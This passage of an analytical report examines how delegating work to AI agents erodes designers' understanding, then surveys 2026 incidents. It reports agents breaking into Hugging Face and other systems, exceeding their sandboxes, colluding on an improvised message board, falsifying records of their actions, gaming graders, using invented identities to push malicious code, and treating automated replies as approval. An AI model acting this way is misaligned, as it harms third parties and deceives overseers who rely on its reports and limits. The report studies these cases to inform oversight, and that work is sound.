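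Neither figure measures lost knowledge, since a careful engineer can understand every line that Claude wrote, and many programmers forget how their own code works. The risk comes from the amount of code. Suppose a team used to write 10,000 lines a month and read all of them. It now merges 50,000 lines, 80% of them written by an agent, and still has time to read only 10,000. The team now knows only a fifth of what it adds to the system. People may lose track of their agents' work because there is too much of it, well before it becomes too hard for them to understand, which is close to Wiener's argument about speed.

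The unread part can matter a great deal to designers of AI models, because small details of training can change a model's dispositions. Suppose an agent writes 5,000 coding exercises for training a new model, and 50 of them have tests the model can pass by cheating. A researcher who had written the exercises by hand might remember rushing some of the tests, but one who approved the agent's summary has no reason to check them. If the model learns to cheat, and the habit spreads as it did in the reward-hacking experiments, its designers will be surprised by the behaviour even though its cause is in their own files.

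This unpredictability differs from the kind in Vinge's principle because the model need not be more capable or more random than before. The information that would explain its behaviour still exists, but the designers would have to spend time finding it. Under the earlier definition, a forecaster with little time does worse, while one with enough time to search all the code and records may do as well as before.

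Some employees say this is already happening. In remarks that Bodkin and colleagues collected, one person at Anthropic describes days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, writes that people are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of research done by models, and that he barely looks at raw code. Another OpenAI researcher says staff now have to ask a second copy of the Astra model to read what the first produced, whereas people were still reading the code one or two generations earlier. These three striking remarks come from a paper that argues for more oversight, and they can't show how common the experience is.

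### What designers still know

OpenAI says that its staff still set its research priorities, and that humans had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. So people still take part, at least in longer work, and someone who can rescue a failing experiment presumably knows something about it.

It is less clear how much users know about the work they delegate. Bodkin and colleagues observe that intervention rates don't distinguish a person who understands the code from one who saw a bad result and told the agent to try again. Users may also intervene less as agents improve. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent needed less help, so users had fewer occasions to learn what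 it was doing.

AI can also add to what designers know. Agents have tested hundreds of possible remedies for alignment failures in a few days, and monitoring models have searched hundreds of thousands of replies for misbehaviour, which would have taken people years. A laboratory may therefore know less about how it built a model and more about how the model behaves. On balance, this could help it predict the model's behaviour, because designers never fully understood what their models had learned, even when people wrote all the code.

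The exchange works only if designers can trust the explanations. A second model may miss the same errors as the first, and a designer who has no independent knowledge of the code can't easily tell a correct explanation from one that is fluent but wrong. The operators Bainbridge described had the same difficulty when they had to judge an automatic system by its own instruments.

### Whether anyone has measured designers' understanding

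No published study directly measures how well AI company staff understand the systems they build, or whether that understanding has declined. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on productivity, automation and human intervention, but Bodkin and colleagues found none on how well staff understand their systems.

To find out, they propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and question the staff responsible for it for perhaps 90 minutes. The staff could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. Together, they would have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their choices. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could explain it. Auditors would not expect them to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry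 as a whole understands.

A modest number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If staff would fail on a quarter of all projects, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, it would take 90 audits for the same chance. Even 17 passes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of about 16%.

The audits would also take time that a company racing its competitors may not want to spend, and staff might prepare for them instead of learning the system. To discourage such preparation, Bodkin and colleagues propose giving short notice and looking for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it. They also cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully, so the prospect of an audit might improve supervision.

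Researchers may be able to explain a training method and still fail to predict the model it produces. A laboratory could test how delegation affects prediction by asking its researchers to forecast the result of each experiment before running it. If their errors were larger on projects led by an agent than on similar projects led by people, that would be direct evidence that delegation makes AI systems harder for their designers to predict.

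## What agents did in 2026 that their developers did not expect

In 2026 several AI developers and testers discovered that their agents had broken into other people's computers, or tried to. In most of these cases, the agents had gone beyond a hacking exercise meant to test how dangerous they could be. The usual safety filters had been switched off for these exercises.

### The attack on Hugging Face

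Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems and moved through them for about three days. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account written for METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

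OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to exploit it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, which proves that it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack used an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

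Each agent had its own sealed-off computer with no direct internet connection, though it could install software from OpenAI's internal store. OpenAI expected the agents to work separately and stay within the exercise. They were instructed to use only the stated flaw and warned that any other method would fail.

Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% can't be solved using the stated flaw, and OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

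On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these exercises found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise, but most of them didn't think this would be enough. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that another program would check the records of their work and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag the wrong way. They spent the following days trying to fool this program. OpenAI wasn't using one, so they could have had perfect scores by handing in the flags they had calculated.

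One agent assigned hundreds of jobs, about a tenth of all those assigned on the message board while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but give the group useful information. Some looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully tested this on a small scale in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

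The agents went to Hugging Face to look for clues about the imagined examiner in records of other ExploitGym runs. On 10 July, one agent found working login details that people had left exposed online. By the next day, agents were inside the company's systems, and in under 13 hours they went from one server to administrator-level access in several parts of the network. About 700 agents took part. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators don't know, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

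### What OpenAI knew beforehand

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its data. It did not discover that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, when it was investigating an alert about agents that had got into its infrastructure. That was nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended.

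They had received several warnings:

| Date | What OpenAI staff saw |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team noticed agents in training using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym run that were exchanging messages; they decided not to stop the run |
| 4 and 5 July | Agents' activity crashed the software store, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it |
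| 7 July | After repairs, OpenAI allowed the security tests to resume |

The new message board appeared a day later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the importance of the earlier messages.

This weakens the incident as evidence that capable agents are unpredictable. A forecaster who had read all of OpenAI's records on 7 July would have thought it fairly likely that agents in the next ExploitGym run would contact each other and try to get out, although nobody could have named Hugging Face as the company that 700 agents would attack. Much of the surprise arose because some staff lacked information that others had. By the earlier definition, the decision-makers were using a much smaller budget than the company as a whole could have given them.

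### What was new

Laboratory studies had already documented reward hacking, and AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, had written about models that cheated in its own hacking tests. OpenAI reported that, on reviewing its records, it found cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found the original, copied it and received a reward. Agents also learned to search their surroundings for other tools when the ones they had been given did not work, and training sometimes rewarded that too.

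OpenAI thinks the message board had a similar origin. It trains its models to divide work using an official collaboration tool, and some of them began improvising other channels when the tool was unavailable. In the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing on data the other agent wasn't meant to have, rose sharply. This is another example of trained behaviour spreading into untrained behaviour, and designers again explained it only after it had happened.

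OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of agents attacking anyone without authorisation. Wijk and colleagues believe that, by working together, the agents reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time.

Tests of single agents would have been a poor guide to what the group did. When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours. If each had a 5% chance of attacking when left to itself, about 27 would have taken part. More than 90% did (at least 480), most of them after others had posted a working method. Copies of one model had received the same suggestion and responded in the same way, a common-mode failure spread by conversation.

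### The dispute over motive

According to OpenAI, the agents were cheating by looking for the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were trying more to learn how the scoring worked than to find answers, since many were already convinced that their exercises had none. Hiding the answers better would discourage copying, but might do little to discourage an agent from trying to find out how to get a good mark for an impossible task.

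Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task and unethical. They joined because they expected the results to help the group, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

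The outside investigation had limits of its own. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed with the company on seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One agent described an attacker's deceptive act without making clear that the act was malicious. The researchers caught that mistake but expect they missed others.

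OpenAI argues that the conditions were unlike those its customers use. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and software from its coding product made agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. If the same reduction had applied in July, seven agents might have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700. But that estimate assumes the agents acted independently, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others.

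### The institute's 122 runs

Later in July, AISI had an incident of its own during a test described in its *Incident Report* (2026). Seven models made a total of 122 attempts at two hacking exercises, in which they had to break into three connected simulated networks and find a flag. AISI gave the agents real internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block hacking. AISI did not expect the agents to use the connection against real people.

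In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test. The counts that AISI published imply the following breakdown.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, software that anyone can inspect and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. They have found no resulting harm, but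 say that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented harm.

The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. If the runs had been independent and the two models equally likely to act this way, Mythos 5 would have accounted for nine or more of the ten runs only about 2% of the time. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, so the total of 17 reflects how far that agent got more than how often Mythos 5 misbehaves.

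The task was also faulty, because in some runs the instructions wrongly suggested that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more extreme methods, as seems to have happened at OpenAI. However, agents also went beyond the test in some runs where the instructions were correct.

People disagree about whether the agents broke any rules. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. But AISI had not told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone, because it had not been clear that a model trained to behave well would need telling. The security expert Schneier (2026) read the published prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. He calls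 this "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way its owner didn't want. A reader of his post pointed out that the prompt also told agents not to give up if their first approach failed.

Schneier's reading fits AISI's test better than it fits the Hugging Face attack, where the instructions ruled out other methods and the agents knew it. His reading doesn't make the behaviour less worrying for someone delegating work, because people rarely list everything an agent must not do. For example, a company that asks an agent to get a contract signed by Friday will not think to forbid it from inventing a second customer to put pressure on the first.

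### The same attack in a simulation

AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, using a simulated internet so that no real people could be affected. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the filters against hacking were off again. AISI counted how often each model completed a supply-chain attack against targets outside the test. In such an attack, harmful code is planted in software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

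These figures rise with each newer model, but they depend on both a model's willingness to attack and its skill. If GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted an attack in a third of their runs, and completed 88% and 19% of those attempts respectively, the results would match AISI's even though both models were equally inclined to attack. AISI also reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out various unsanctioned activities at a higher rate, which suggests that skill isn't the whole explanation. A completed attack does the same damage either way, but designers would need different remedies for a model that had become more willing to attack and one that had only become more able.

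GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An approval step therefore offers little protection if nobody reads the requests, and it may give an agent a reason to go ahead.

OpenAI, by contrast, says in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, citing its own tests on the simulated coding tasks described earlier. Both results could be right, because one concerns ordinary work by OpenAI's staff and the other a hacking exercise without filters. When it released the model, OpenAI also published a rate of 12% from AISI's exercises, compared with the later 29.2%, so the result probably depends on the version of the test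 and on what counts as an attack. A company can't use any of these numbers to work out how often the model would overstep in its own accounts department.

AISI also warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The July incident partly reduces this concern, since Mythos 5 had tried the same kind of attack on a real project. But Mythos 5 is another company's model, and AISI can't say whether or when it understood that its targets were real.

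### A hacking test that fell early

AISI's clearest failure of prediction concerned a model's ability to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute spent five months building, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. In December, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all 12 attempts. If the attempts were independent, AISI can be 95% confident that the model's success rate is above 78%.

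GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, though its typical run took 42.6 hours, compared with 15.4 for its successor. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6 Astra had been released about three months before AISI announced this ability, so the ability may have existed for that long.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution. The models' filters were off, no human defenders were watching the network, one important protection was missing, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Without that error, the prediction might have lasted longer. The agents did not misbehave, since they did what AISI had asked and stayed inside the simulation. The result was unexpected because one model failed completely and its successor succeeded completely, and jumps like this make single abilities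 hard to forecast.

### Break-ins with less detail

Less is known about other cases. Help Net Security reports that Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's hacking tests in 2026. Anthropic meant the models to attack practice targets, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment, run by another company, connected to the internet.

Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, made a similar mistake. Its exercise included a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, which had internet access by accident, broke into the real website. If they mistook it for the practice target, they were carrying out their assigned task on the wrong site.

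In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent opened both public and non-public files. Help Net Security's short account doesn't give the agent's task or permissions, so readers can't judge from it whether OpenAI could have expected this.

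### Why a list of incidents can't give a rate

So many cases in half a year look like a trend, and they may be one. But the number of incidents that the public hears about is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{reported incidents} = N \times p \times d$$

*N* is the number of times people ran agents, *p* is the chance that a run leads to an incident, and *d* is the chance that someone notices the incident and makes it public. The table gives invented figures for two halves of a year.

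| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Runs (*N*) | 1 million | 3 million |
| Chance of an incident (*p*) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of noticing and reporting it (*d*) | 20% | 70% |
| Reported incidents | 2 | 21 |

Reports rise more than tenfold even though the agents are no more likely to cause trouble than before. If they were half as likely to cause trouble, reports would still rise fivefold.

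The number of agent runs, the effort organisations put into finding incidents and their willingness to report them probably all changed in 2026. The Hugging Face attack gave other organisations a reason to look for similar behaviour and to admit what they found. AISI is now auditing its past tests for incidents it missed, and OpenAI has reviewed millions of old runs with improved search methods. Both reviews will turn up cases from before anyone was counting. Nobody has published how many agent runs took place in 2026, or how many ended without incident.

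Even in the best-documented case, the share of agents that attacked is uncertain, because OpenAI withheld the exact number of ExploitGym agents. If it launched 20,000, about 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face, and if it launched 80,000, under 1% did. The two models' attack rates can't be compared either. The research model supplied about 95% of the attackers, but if it also supplied 95% of the agents in the test, the two models attacked at about the same rate.

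The cases were also far from typical of how people use agents. In the hacking tests, staff removed filters, set extremely hard problems and asked the agents to break into something. Going too far was therefore a smaller step than it would be in ordinary work. Figures from these tests are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but multiplying 29.2% by the number of people who use GPT-6 Astra can't be used to estimate how often this happens in everyday use.

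A few comparisons avoid this problem. AISI published its total of 122 runs and gave several models the same test in its simulation. OpenAI measured rates over the course of a training run, so its finding that agents increasingly probed their surroundings can't be due to more agents or more publicity. These comparisons support the view that some recent models overstep their limits more readily than others under pressure. They provide little evidence about whether agents overall became more dangerous in 2026.

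### Sceptics and people who see a warning

The incidents don't look like a stunt to show off how powerful the developers' new tools are, though Out-Law reports that some commentators suspect this. AI companies do benefit from a reputation for powerful products, but Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own and announced it before OpenAI knew of any connection, and OpenAI's report is largely a record of warnings that its staff missed.

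A better objection is that the word "rogue" shifts blame from people to software. One reader of Schneier's post called the idea of runaway AI a way for big companies to avoid responsibility, and another said AISI should simply have blocked the agents from writing to the internet. AISI largely accepts the second point. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

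Better containment would have prevented the harm, but it would not have made the behaviour easier to predict. Even if weak containment is to blame, it is useful to know that these agents will try to get past it. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The concern is reasonable, because these agents left a great deal of evidence and later ones may leave less. They discussed cheating openly in their written reasoning, and the falsified records that investigators found were crude.

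### Which cases support which claim

Zero Energy is good evidence for one part of the prediction claim, since specialists made a definite forecast about a new model's ability and were wrong within months. But these specialists were testers, and OpenAI may have expected its model to do better. The cooperation between agents in July and the invented identities in AISI's test also support the claim. AISI admits that it did not anticipate how severe the behaviour would be. It also says that knowing about past incidents helps testers find related failures, but that finding new kinds before they happen remains an unsolved problem.

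It is less clear whether capability caused those surprises. OpenAI describes its research model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but trained to be more persistent. It also found that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. Both findings suggest that self-direction was a cause. Agents that keep working on a hopeless task for days, with nobody to tell them to stop, have more opportunities to try something their designers never considered.

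The Hugging Face attack and AISI's 122 runs are the best evidence for the delegation claim. In the attack, tens of thousands of agents worked for long periods on the same faulty set of tasks, and in AISI's runs, agents had a live connection to real people. A single agent that had given up after an hour, or one with no route to the outside, could have done little damage. An agent's authority is usually judged by the access it was granted, but the attack shows that this can understate the risk. OpenAI had not granted its agents internet access, so on paper they had very little authority. The harm a failure can do depends on what an agent can actually reach, including by getting past limits, and a more capable agent can get past more of them.

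The cases at Irregular and Anthropic are mainly evidence of poor containment. Someone told a model to attack a target and accidentally connected it to real systems, and an attack program with no intelligence might have done the same harm. If records showed that the models had recognised the targets as real and carried on, the cases would become evidence about how predictable they are. The Medicare break-in can't be classified yet. If the agent was doing ordinary work for a user, the case would be more important than its brief treatment suggests, because the special conditions of a hacking test wouldn't explain it.
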